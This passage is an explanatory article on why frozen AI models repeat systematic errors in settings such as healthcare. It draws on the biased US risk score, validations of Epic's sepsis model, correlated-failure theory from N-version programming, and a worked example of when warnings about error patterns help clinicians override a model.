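# Frozen AI models that repeat systematic errors, and how those errors are mitigated

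## Frozen models, systematic errors and the people who rely on them

A frozen AI model's learned parameters stay the same after deployment. Medical regulators often call such a model "locked". Because use does not change the model, it tends to repeat the same kind of mistake on the same kind of case. The people who work with it have to notice the mistake and account for it, or they pass it on.

One example of a repeated mistake comes from a risk score that US health systems used to pick patients for programmes offering dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex needs. The system automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to their family doctors for consideration. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their medical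 records. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, while White patients had 3.8. In a simulation, removing this gap raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The error came from training, as such errors usually do. The developer had built the score to predict medical costs as a stand-in for medical need, and Black patients generated about $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups but understated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues do not say whether the developer had locked the algorithm. Locking it would have kept the error in place, but retraining on another year of costs would probably have reproduced the same gap.

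### What is fixed and what is not

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that turn an input into an output. A simple example is the first model from Epic, a US supplier of electronic health records, for predicting sepsis, the body's dangerous response to a severe infection. According to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, it is a form of logistic regression. Logistic regression multiplies each item of patient data, such as a laboratory value, by a learned weight and converts the sum into a likelihood. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the outputs fit past cases with known answers. Large language models also get their weights from training, but they have vastly more of them.

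Deployment begins when an organisation starts running a trained model on new cases. A frozen model's weights do not change after deployment. If the model misdiagnoses a patient and a doctor later records the right diagnosis, that correction does not change the model.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defined locked algorithms in a 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. A locked algorithm does not change with use and always returns the same output for a given input. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning after release, so its output for the same input can change after an update.

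The FDA's definition suits the sepsis model better than it suits language models, whose output usually depends partly on chance. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) describe a "locked" language model in their proposed hospital audit, but they also cite evidence that repeated runs on identical inputs return inconsistent answers. In such a model, the probability of each possible answer to a given input stays fixed. If it recommends the wrong dose in four runs out of ten, it will keep doing so at about that rate.

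A product built on a frozen model can still change. A hospital or vendor can rewrite the prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives along with the user's question, or move the threshold above which a score triggers an alert. The input data can also change without anyone intending to affect the model. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes a breast-screening system whose recall rate tripled after a routine software update to the mammography equipment slightly changed the images. The AI model itself had not changed. The remedy the paper describes is to reset the decision threshold for the new scanner software, which leaves the model's parameters as they were.

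A user who points out a chat model's mistake may get better answers for the rest of the conversation, because the model receives the conversation so far as part of its input. This can look like learning, but the model's parameters do not change, and a new conversation starts without the correction. Some products save notes from earlier conversations and insert them into later ones, which also changes only the input.

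### Errors, subgroups and measures

A systematic error recurs in cases that share a feature, as when the risk score underestimated illness among Black patients. Random errors occur in cases with nothing in common, so staff cannot predict the next one. The cases that share a feature form a subgroup, such as patients scanned on one make of machine. An error pattern is a description of the cases where the errors occur that a person can use, such as "the score runs too low for Black patients with several chronic illnesses".

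When separately built models choose the same wrong answer, the cause is probably something about the case rather than chance. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on difficult real patient cases. In nine of its 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. Six of the seven chose the same operation for a patient who needed conservative care. Because the test uses edge cases, these figures are weak evidence of how often such errors occur in ordinary practice.

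Four measures describe how well a model performs overall. In an imaginary hospital, 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and a model raises an alert for 80 of those 100 and for 90 of the other 900.

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags: here 80 of 100, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model leaves alone: 810 of 900, or 90%.
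- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are right: 80 of 170, or 47%.
- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking across all thresholds. An AUC of 0.85 means that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it 85 times in 100. At 0.5 it does no better than a coin.

Lowering the alert threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, so a hospital can trade missed patients against false alarms without changing the model. Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, and the positive predictive value would fall to 14%.

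The Epic models show the same effect in practice. In earlier research on admitted patients, the first version at standard alert settings missed two of every three patients with sepsis (33% sensitivity), and about seven in eight of its alerts were false (12% positive predictive value). Its AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Version 2 ranks patients better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covers 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, reports an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, but still a low positive predictive value and a high alert burden.

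When these figures are calculated over all patients, they do not show which patients the errors affect. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 95% in nine-tenths of the patients with a disease and 50% in the remaining tenth. Its overall sensitivity is 90.5%. Staff who see only that number will not know that the model misses half the patients in the smaller group.

### Advice and the person who decides

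In decision support, a model advises a person, who makes the decision. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) deals with software that helps health professionals prevent, diagnose or treat disease. Models also advise people outside medicine, such as those who screen calls to child welfare hotlines.

Whether people catch an AI model's errors depends partly on their mental model of it, which is their working idea of when it is right and when it is wrong. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, treat this mental model as the basis for accepting or overriding an output. For example, a nurse who has repeatedly seen a sepsis alert misfire on patients just out of surgery might discount it for those patients but keep acting on it for others. This is appropriate reliance, which means following the model where it is likely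 to be right and overriding it where it is likely to be wrong. After enough false alarms, she may instead start ignoring every alert, including the correct ones.

She may also keep following all of them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, recounts that researchers first described the bias in aviation. In its guidance, the FDA distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because no prompt came. The FDA expects the bias to be stronger in urgent situations, where clinicians lack time to weigh other information.

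A frozen model's weaknesses should be easier for users to learn than a changing model's, because they stay the same. Cabrera and colleagues cite earlier work in which people collaborated best with systems whose errors were predictable and simple to describe. Predictability helps only if users see enough cases and their outcomes to recognise the pattern.

The doctors who worked with the US risk score corrected little of its bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled in the programme, compared with the 18.3% expected from random selection among patients with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues could not distinguish that difference from chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%. The doctors chose before the study made the pattern public, so these figures are not evidence of what doctors who knew about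 the bias would have done.

### Why developers and hospitals freeze models

Models are frozen mainly because of validation. A test on 10,000 patients is evidence about the version of the model that was tested, and once the parameters change, nobody can be sure that the result still holds. The FDA noted in 2019 that the AI software it had authorized was typically locked, and that later changes to an algorithm would probably need a new review. *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* describes an "update problem" in which a regulator must choose between authorizing only the version that the manufacturer submitted and permitting one that keeps learning.

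Freezing also makes results reproducible. If a patient is harmed, investigators will want to run the same input again and see the output that the doctor saw, which an adaptive algorithm may no longer produce. Hospitals comparing their experience also need to know that they used the same model.

An update can raise a model's average accuracy and still introduce errors on cases that the old version handled well. Users who have learned to trust the model on those cases get no signal that their understanding of it is out of date. Cabrera and colleagues count this mismatch as a source of new failures.

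A frozen model stays the same while patients and equipment change. Kellie Owens, in The Hastings Center's *For Ethical Use of AI in Medicine, Don't Overlook Maintenance and Repair*, argues that developers often check for unequal performance only at initial deployment. She adds that researchers have identified harms from some tools, but that little effort has gone into repairing the damage.

### Why known failures go unfixed

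Cabrera and colleagues give several reasons why developers often do not repair a model even when they know where it fails. A neural network, the kind of model behind most modern AI, has no single line of code that produces a given mistake, so a developer cannot correct one behaviour and be certain that the others will not change. Cabrera and colleagues also report that Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, found practitioners who avoided or limited updates because they feared breaking their models.

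Cabrera and colleagues also cite *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (Holstein and colleagues, 2018) for the claim that attempts to fix one problem would often cause unrelated failures, but the paper's interviews support a weaker claim. Practitioners often said that fear of side effects deterred them. One recalled that measurements might improve after a change while users found the system worse for their purposes. Several teams preferred to apply many local patches, such as blocking a particular output, rather than work on the root cause, and some of those patches caused unfairness of their own. Other workarounds succeeded. For example, when an image captioner kept labelling female doctors as nurses, the team replaced both words in its output with "healthcare professional".

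Getting the right training data is another obstacle. Cabrera and colleagues point out that collecting new examples takes money and time, and that the ones a repair needs, such as recordings of diverse accents, may be hard to get. In interviews by Holstein and colleagues, one developer called collecting more data a last resort, although a manager on another team started with it. A third practitioner said that early estimates of how much data a fix would require were often wrong, which wastes time when each attempt takes two weeks.

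Some teams could not tell whether a complaint was a one-off or a sign of a systematic error, so they struggled to persuade colleagues that a repair was worthwhile. Only 21% of survey respondents said their team gave fairness a high priority. The study dealt with fairness problems in industry products, and the researchers sought out teams that had drawn media coverage, so makers of clinical software may judge differently whether a repair is worthwhile.

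Some known failures can be fixed. After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer of the risk score, the company reproduced their finding in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. Together, they then tried a training target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. At equal scores, Black patients' excess of chronic conditions fell by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. They planned to include such improvements in a future round of development. Until a repaired version arrives, a hospital that keeps using the old one depends on its staff to catch the errors.

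That dependence raises three questions. Why do a frozen model's errors repeat, and how well can anyone predict which cases they will affect? Do people who know about an error pattern, whether from a warning, an explanation or their own experience, compensate for it? What evidence should a hospital, or any other organisation that acts on a model's advice, require before relying on people to do so?

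## Why a frozen model repeats its errors, in theory

### The error region

A frozen model can be treated as a fixed function that assigns one output to every possible input. The inputs for which the output is wrong make up the model's error region. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) similarly divided a program's possible inputs into those on which it fails and those on which it works. How often the program fails depends on how often the failing inputs arrive, which they described with a "usage distribution".

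The same model therefore has the same error region at any two hospitals, but its error rate can differ between them. If 2% of one hospital's patients fall in the region and 6% of the other's do, the second hospital gets three times as many errors per patient. The number of errors also grows with use, so a model with a 2% error rate makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases and 20,000 in a million, all on the same kinds of patient. A model that misreads one type of scan affects patients at every site that uses it, while a doctor who does so affects only their own patients.

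A second copy of the model has the same error region as the first. If the output depends only on the input, the two copies always agree, so their agreement is no evidence that the answer is right.

This account assumes that each input has one right answer, which is not always true in medicine. Two patients can have identical recorded data even though only one has sepsis. The model gives both the same score, so any threshold misclassifies one of them. A nurse at the bedside may notice a difference that is not in the data.

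### Repeated runs of a language model

A language model's answers depend partly on chance, so asking it the same question several times and taking the most common answer removes some of its errors. This technique is called self-consistency.

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs moves the result towards the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose a model recommends the wrong dose in four runs out of ten and the right dose in the other six. A majority vote over three independent runs is wrong 35% of the time, over 11 runs 25%, and over 101 runs about 2%. If the model instead recommends the wrong dose in six runs out of ten, the vote is wrong 65% of the time over three runs and about 98% over 101. A language model's random errors are those it makes on inputs where its most likely answer is right. Its errors on inputs where its most likely answer is wrong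 are systematic, and repeated runs will not average them out.

The random part of a model's error can be large. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of the language model PaLM, whose score on school mathematics problems rose from 56.5% to 74.4% when its answers were chosen by a vote over 40 runs. The right answer can win with only 30% of the runs if the other runs are scattered across different wrong answers.

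Systematic error matters more on harder questions, and an average can hide it. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had two small language models answer 198 graduate-level science questions at least 64 times each. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% and 65.7% of the questions, respectively. The averages rose because large gains on a minority of questions outweighed these losses. The models were weak and the questions difficult, so the proportions probably do not carry over to current models, but the mechanism does not depend on a model's size.

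*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines an error as self-consistent if 15 further runs all repeat it. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, the larger models made far fewer scattered errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Detectors that look for disagreement between runs cannot find self-consistent errors. For one Llama model on science questions, such a detector had an AUC of 0.88 on scattered errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones, slightly worse than chance.

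Models that reason step by step before answering make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain are more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on, typically by about 13 percentage points. The result held when Althoubi compared only problems the model got wrong in both modes.

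### How an error region arises

Several ways of achieving a low average error in training leave the model wrong about particular kinds of new case.

A model can make systematic errors by relying on a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but is not reliably connected with it. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. A model can reduce its training error by recognising the machine instead of the disease. It will then tend to overestimate illness in healthier patients who were X-rayed in bed and underestimate it in sick patients who walked to the radiology department. According to ecancer's *Radiologists, AI systems show differences in breast cancer screenings*, neural networks reading mammograms used tiny details scattered across the image, mostly outside the areas that radiologists considered important. Those details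 could be real signs of cancer that people overlook, so the finding does not prove that the networks used a shortcut, but it does mean that a radiologist may be unable to predict from the image where the model will fail.

A proxy label is a recorded quantity used in place of the one a model is meant to predict, such as medical costs in place of medical need in the US risk score. Even a model that predicts the proxy perfectly is wrong wherever the proxy differs from the real target. Labels can also be unreliable. Rotalinti and colleagues give the example of software that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and applies the label "No Finding" inconsistently when the wording is ambiguous. They also note that hospitals define sepsis differently, and that models trained on one definition have done poorly in hospitals that use another.

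Small subgroups have little influence on a model's average error during training. If a subgroup makes up 1% of the training data and the model is wrong about half of it, those errors add only half a percentage point to the overall error rate. Correcting them would barely lower the average, and the training data contains few examples from which to learn the correction. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that detects early Alzheimer's disease from speech. Its developers trained it on native English speakers from one region, and when doctors use it nationally, it flags healthy people with other accents as impaired.

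The threshold that turns a score into an action also affects the error region. A model may rank patients well and still miss a whole band of them because the threshold is too high. A threshold that suits one use can be wrong for another. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that a screening programme may tolerate extra false alarms, while in diagnosis or triage a small rise in missed cases can be dangerous.

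Finally, the world can change while the model does not. Rotalinti and colleagues separate three types of this "drift":

- Covariate drift is a change in the mix of inputs, such as an ageing population or a new scanner. It changes how many cases fall in the error region.
- Target drift is a change in how common the outcome is. As the sepsis example in the previous section showed, this alters the share of alerts that are false.
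- Concept drift is a change in the relationship between the input and the right answer, so outputs that used to be right become wrong and the error region itself changes.

Vaccination made COVID-19 infection less deadly, so a model frozen beforehand could overestimate the danger to vaccinated patients. Using a model can also cause drift. A sepsis alert that prompts early treatment changes the patient's condition and the tests doctors order, which changes the data the model receives.

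### When a second judgement catches the error

A person can correct a model's error only by judging that case correctly. How often this fails depends on how often the person and the model would each be wrong, and on whether they tend to be wrong about the same cases:

P(both wrong) = P(model wrong) × P(human wrong) + covariance

The product is the rate of shared errors to expect if the errors were unrelated. The covariance is the true rate minus that figure, so the equation always holds. For a model with a fixed error region, the covariance equals the model's error rate multiplied by the difference between people's error rate inside the region and their error rate on all cases. If people find the model's bad cases harder than average, the covariance is positive and they catch fewer errors than independence would predict, while easier cases make it negative and they catch more.

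Two judges' error rates do not determine how often both are wrong on the same case. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives an example with error rates of 10% and 5%. If the errors are independent, both judges are wrong on 0.5% of cases. If every error of the better judge is also an error of the other, both are wrong on 5%. If the model is the judge with the 10% rate and a person is the other, the person would correctly judge 95% of the cases the model gets wrong in the first situation, but only 50% in the second.

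The reasoning behind the equation comes from work on software for critical uses such as flight control. Engineers had hoped to make such software safer through N-version programming, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. Eckhardt and Lee showed why programs written independently need not fail independently, contrary to what the engineers had assumed. They imagined a large population of programmers and asked, for each input, what share of them would write a program that fails on it. Later work, including *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, calls this share the input's difficulty.

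If an input has difficulty *d*, meaning that a randomly chosen program fails on it with probability *d*, then two programs chosen at random both fail on it with probability *d*². The average of *d*² over all inputs equals the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of difficulty. Suppose no program fails on 99% of inputs, and half of all programs fail on each of the other 1%. The average program then fails on 0.5% of inputs, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs. The true figure is 0.25%, a hundred times higher. This happens even if the programmers never communicate, because some inputs are hard for all of them.

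A variance cannot be negative, so two programs drawn from the same population fail together at least as often as independence predicts. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to programs developed by different methods. Each method can have its own pattern of difficulty, so the covariance between the two patterns replaces the variance. This covariance can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. A person and a model are like two programs developed by different methods, because each can have its own pattern of difficulty.

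Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two US universities each write a program from the same specification and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program was part of an anti-missile system and had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

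Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 127 would be expected if they failed independently at their individual rates. Eight programs failed at once on two of those cases. Some programmers had made the same geometry mistake. They checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every case where the second did.

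The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs and did not show that voting was useless. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical calculations, voting still reduced failures greatly, but bringing the failure rate below one in a billion took 17 versions instead of five. Where more than half of the versions fail on an input, however, adding versions makes the vote worse, just as extra runs do for a language model whose most likely answer is wrong. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce the faults behind the overlapping failures.

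Separately built AI models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two language models often agree when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do this more often. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine together gave about as much information as 2.2 independent judges would. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8% of the time.

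A different model can still be a better check than another run of the same one. Tan and colleagues found that a larger Llama model consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which one Qwen model made self-consistent errors. But the second model also has to be accurate. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one way of reading the models' internal states. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

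People may share fewer errors with models than models share with each other. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written medical cases that found this pattern for physicians and language models. But they also cite evidence from mammography that lesions radiologists find difficult tend to be difficult for AI too. The covariance between human and model errors could therefore be positive or negative in a given clinic, and staff can learn which only by comparing clinicians and the model on the same cases.

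These calculations also assume that the two judgements are separate. Amoei and colleagues describe an analysis of 58 cases from a randomized trial. The model reproduced every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, but in only 3% when it answered first. A clinician who sees the model's answer first may be influenced in the same way and repeat errors they would not have made alone.

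### What a warning can achieve: a worked example

A person who would correctly judge most of the cases a model handles badly still has to know when to override it. In a constructed example, a model handles 100,000 cases and does badly on a subgroup of 5,000. It is wrong on 60% of the subgroup and 2% of the other 95,000 cases. That makes 4,900 errors, 3,000 in the subgroup and 1,900 elsewhere, so 5% of the cases account for 61% of the errors.

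Suppose the users, working alone, would be wrong on 20% of the subgroup and 10% of the rest. They would make 10,500 errors, compared with the model's 4,900, so they do better by following the model than by deciding every case themselves. Suppose also that each case has two possible answers and that, within the subgroup and within the rest, the users' errors are unrelated to the model's. The users would then correctly decide about 4,110 of the 4,900 cases the model gets wrong, but they would be wrong on about 9,710 cases that the model gets right. When they disagree with the model, it is right about 70% of the time, so a sensible user who knows nothing about the error pattern should usually defer to it.

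Users who are warned about the specific subgroup know when to trust their own judgment over the model's, because they are right in 86% of disagreements within the subgroup and only 16% elsewhere. The table gives the number of errors when users decide alone on the cases they believe belong to the subgroup and follow the model on all others.

| What users do | Errors in the subgroup | Errors elsewhere | Total |
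|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the model every time | 3,000 | 1,900 | 4,900 |
| Recognise every subgroup case; own error there 20% | 1,000 | 1,900 | 2,900 |
| Recognise every subgroup case; own error there 70% | 3,500 | 1,900 | 5,400 |
| Recognise 70% of subgroup cases; wrongly override 10% of the rest | 1,600 | 2,660 | 4,260 |
| Recognise 70% of subgroup cases; wrongly override 20% of the rest | 1,600 | 3,420 | 5,020 |

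In the last two rows, the users' own error rate is again 20% in the subgroup and 10% elsewhere. With 70% recognition, they decide 3,500 subgroup cases themselves and get 700 wrong. They follow the model on the other 1,500 and get 900 wrong, for a total of 1,600 subgroup errors. If they also override the model on 9,500 ordinary cases, they make 950 errors, and the model makes 1,710 on the remaining 85,500. The total is 4,260, so the warning prevents 640 errors. If they override 19,000 ordinary cases instead, they make 1,900 errors, and the model makes 1,520 on the remaining 76,000. The total is then 5,020, which is 120 more than without the warning.

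A warning helps only if users can recognise the cases it covers. A doctor who does not yet know which form of a disease a patient has can do little with the warning "The model does badly on patients with a rare form of the disease". When users miss some subgroup cases, they follow the model as before, so the warning does no new harm but helps less. If users recognised 70% of the subgroup cases and never wrongly overrode the model, the total would be 3,500 instead of 2,900.

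Users also have to avoid applying the pattern too widely. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), a study of automated corrections to language models' answers, calls an override that corrects an error a "rescue" and one that spoils a correct answer a "regression". In the example, each subgroup case that users recognise prevents 0.4 errors on average, because their own error rate is 20% and the model's is 60%. Each ordinary case they wrongly override adds 0.08 errors. One recognised case therefore offsets five wrong overrides, but there are 19 ordinary cases for every case in the subgroup. The warning stops helping once users wrongly override about 18% of the ordinary cases. This limit is lower for smaller subgroups.

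Finally, users have to do better than the model on the cases they take over. In the third row of the table, they recognise the subgroup perfectly but still add 500 errors, because they are wrong on 70% of it and the model on only 60%. This can easily happen if the subgroup is hard for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. When a case has only two possible answers, users could reverse the model's answer throughout the subgroup, which would leave them wrong on 40% of it and reduce the total to 3,900 errors. When there are many possible diagnoses or doses, users who know that the model is probably wrong still don't know the right answer, so the warning helps only if they can consult a specialist or order another test.

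## Systematic errors measured in models' outputs

The most direct way to find a model's systematic errors is to run it on past cases, compare its outputs with what happened, and see which kinds of cases it got wrong. These studies involve no users, so they can cover tens of thousands of patients. Their results depend heavily on what the researchers count as the right answer and how they divide the patients into groups.

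### A sepsis model at different hospitals

In 2021, when hundreds of US hospitals were already using the first version of Epic's sepsis model, University of Michigan researchers published what they described as its first independent validation. The model had scored 27,697 adults every 15 minutes during 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. The researchers compared those scores with cases of sepsis, using a definition that combined federal surveillance criteria with diagnosis codes backed by clinical signs. They found an AUC of 0.63, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short*, while Epic's internal documentation gave 0.76 to 0.83.

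The 33% sensitivity and 12% positive predictive value given earlier come from this study. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model flagged 6,971 stays, but only 843 of them involved sepsis, and it missed the other 1,709 cases. Doctors gave antibiotics in time in all but 183 of the 843 correctly flagged stays, so most of the correct alerts could have added little. Staff would have had to investigate about 38 flagged stays for each patient whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

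Epic replied that the researchers had left out the tuning that hospitals must do before using the model. It also said that their alert threshold was low and suited a rapid response team but not ward doctors and nurses. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company as saying that the model would probably have identified the 183 patients if the hospital had used it in real time.

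The argument about the threshold addresses only part of the criticism, because a higher threshold would have made the model miss even more sepsis cases than the two-thirds it already missed, and its AUC would have been the same. The two sides also disagreed about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise.

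Later studies found that the model's accuracy varied by site. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that it performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several health conditions. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that in two county emergency departments in 2023, it detected only 14.7% of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

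Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own past patients' data before they use it. The table compares results for the two versions, counted per hospital stay or visit.

| Where and when | Version | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, 2018–19 | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Four US health systems, 2023–25 | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% (fixed by the researchers) | 7–14% |
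| The same four systems | 2 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (fixed by the researchers) | 13–26% |
| Mass General Brigham, 2024 | 2 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tufts Medicine, 2024 | 2 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, both versions of the sepsis model scored the same patients, and the second version did better at every site and every threshold. But more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. The score at which the second version caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 in one health system to 37 in another, so a hospital that copies its threshold from elsewhere may get far more or far fewer alerts than it expects.

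These figures leave out some of the errors. Version 2 gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a blood count was available. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If the researchers had counted these patients as missed, the sensitivity there would have been about 42% instead of 60%.

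A model can also get a high AUC from easy comparisons. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 on 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts. The AUC was 0.89 for all visits but only 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department, who made up about three-quarters of the sepsis cases. About two-thirds of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and very few of those patients had sepsis. The AUC for all visits therefore partly reflects the model's ability to separate seriously ill patients from people well enough to go home, which staff can often do without a model.

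Dutta and colleagues also tested whether the model's performance depended on doctors already suspecting sepsis. Doctors who suspect sepsis often order a lactate test, and a model that receives data on their actions can raise its score in response. When they used only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. It did not fall when they used only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. The AUC also varied with the definition of sepsis, at 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 for three commonly used definitions.

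*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a study at Tufts, found that the model's errors differed by age. In patients under 34, the model caught only 35% of sepsis cases but rarely raised false alarms. In patients over 69, it caught 67% but falsely flagged about a third of those without sepsis. The 35% figure is uncertain because only 54 of the younger patients had sepsis.

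In the same evaluation, the model's measured accuracy depended heavily on what counted as one prediction. Studies usually give each patient a single score. For patients who developed sepsis, the Tufts researchers used the highest score from the eight hours beforehand, and for everyone else they used the highest score of the whole stay. This method ignores earlier false alarms for patients who later develop sepsis. When the researchers instead judged the scores hour by hour, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for every correct one rose from six to 24. The hourly figures are closer to what staff experience, but they also depend on choices such as how early an alert can come and still count as correct.

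### What a hip-fracture model learned

The sepsis studies show how often a model is wrong, but usually not why. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues investigated what a model relied on. They trained neural networks on 17,587 hip X-rays, about 3% of which showed a fracture. A network given only the image detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78.

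Networks trained on the same images could also identify the scanner almost perfectly, and they predicted whether the doctor had marked the X-ray as a priority with an AUC of 0.79. These details help predict fractures. A model that used only hospital data of this kind had an AUC of 0.89, higher than the image network's. The best model combined the image with hospital data and patient data, such as age and whether the patient had recently fallen, and had an AUC of 0.91.

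Badgeley and colleagues tested whether the image network was using such clues instead of the fracture itself. They kept the same 207 X-rays with fractures but varied the set of X-rays without fractures. When they chose that set at random, the AUC was 0.77. It was 0.76 when the two groups had similar ages and the same mix of men and women, and 0.67 when they were also alike in weight, pain and recent falls. When the groups were alike in hospital data as well, the AUC fell to 0.52, about the same as guessing. The 0.91 is the combined model's result, so balancing lowered the image network's AUC from 0.78 to 0.52.

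Suppose a network gives a high fracture score to every X-ray from the emergency department's scanner. In an ordinary test set, it will rank most fracture patients above most others, because patients with fractures usually come through the emergency department. If the patients without fractures were X-rayed on the same scanner, they will get the same high scores, and the network can't tell the two groups apart. A network that recognised broken bone would still rank the fracture patients higher.

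Badgeley and colleagues repeated this test on another team's hip-fracture model, which kept an AUC of 0.99 after balancing, although they had fewer variables to balance. Their own network used images reduced to 299 by 299 pixels. Fine fracture lines may not be visible at that size, which would have left the network little to learn from except the circumstances of the X-ray.

A doctor who uses a model like this may count the same evidence twice. If she knows that a patient has just fallen, and the model's score is high partly because the image contains signs of a recent fall, some of the score reflects what she already knows. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who combines the image network's score with patient data as if the two were unrelated. The AUC was 0.84, slightly below the 0.86 of a model trained on both together, but the simulated doctor combined the evidence more consistently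 than a real one would.

### Errors that depend on the outcome chosen

The bias in the US risk score showed up only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the score with medical records instead of costs. Adding health to the training target removed 84% of the gap in illness, which suggests most of the error came from the choice of target. A hospital that tests a model only against the developer's target cannot find this kind of error.

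Sometimes no true outcome exists, and researchers can only check whether a model treats equivalent cases alike. For *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,152 descriptions of fictional patients and asked ten language model versions from five families for a diagnosis. Half described clear cases of anorexia, in patients who counted every calorie and still feared gaining weight. The other half were ambiguous and mentioned, for example, reduced appetite and social withdrawal after a stressful event. Within each matched set, the descriptions differed only in the opening lines about the patient's gender, race, age, income, English proficiency and place of residence.

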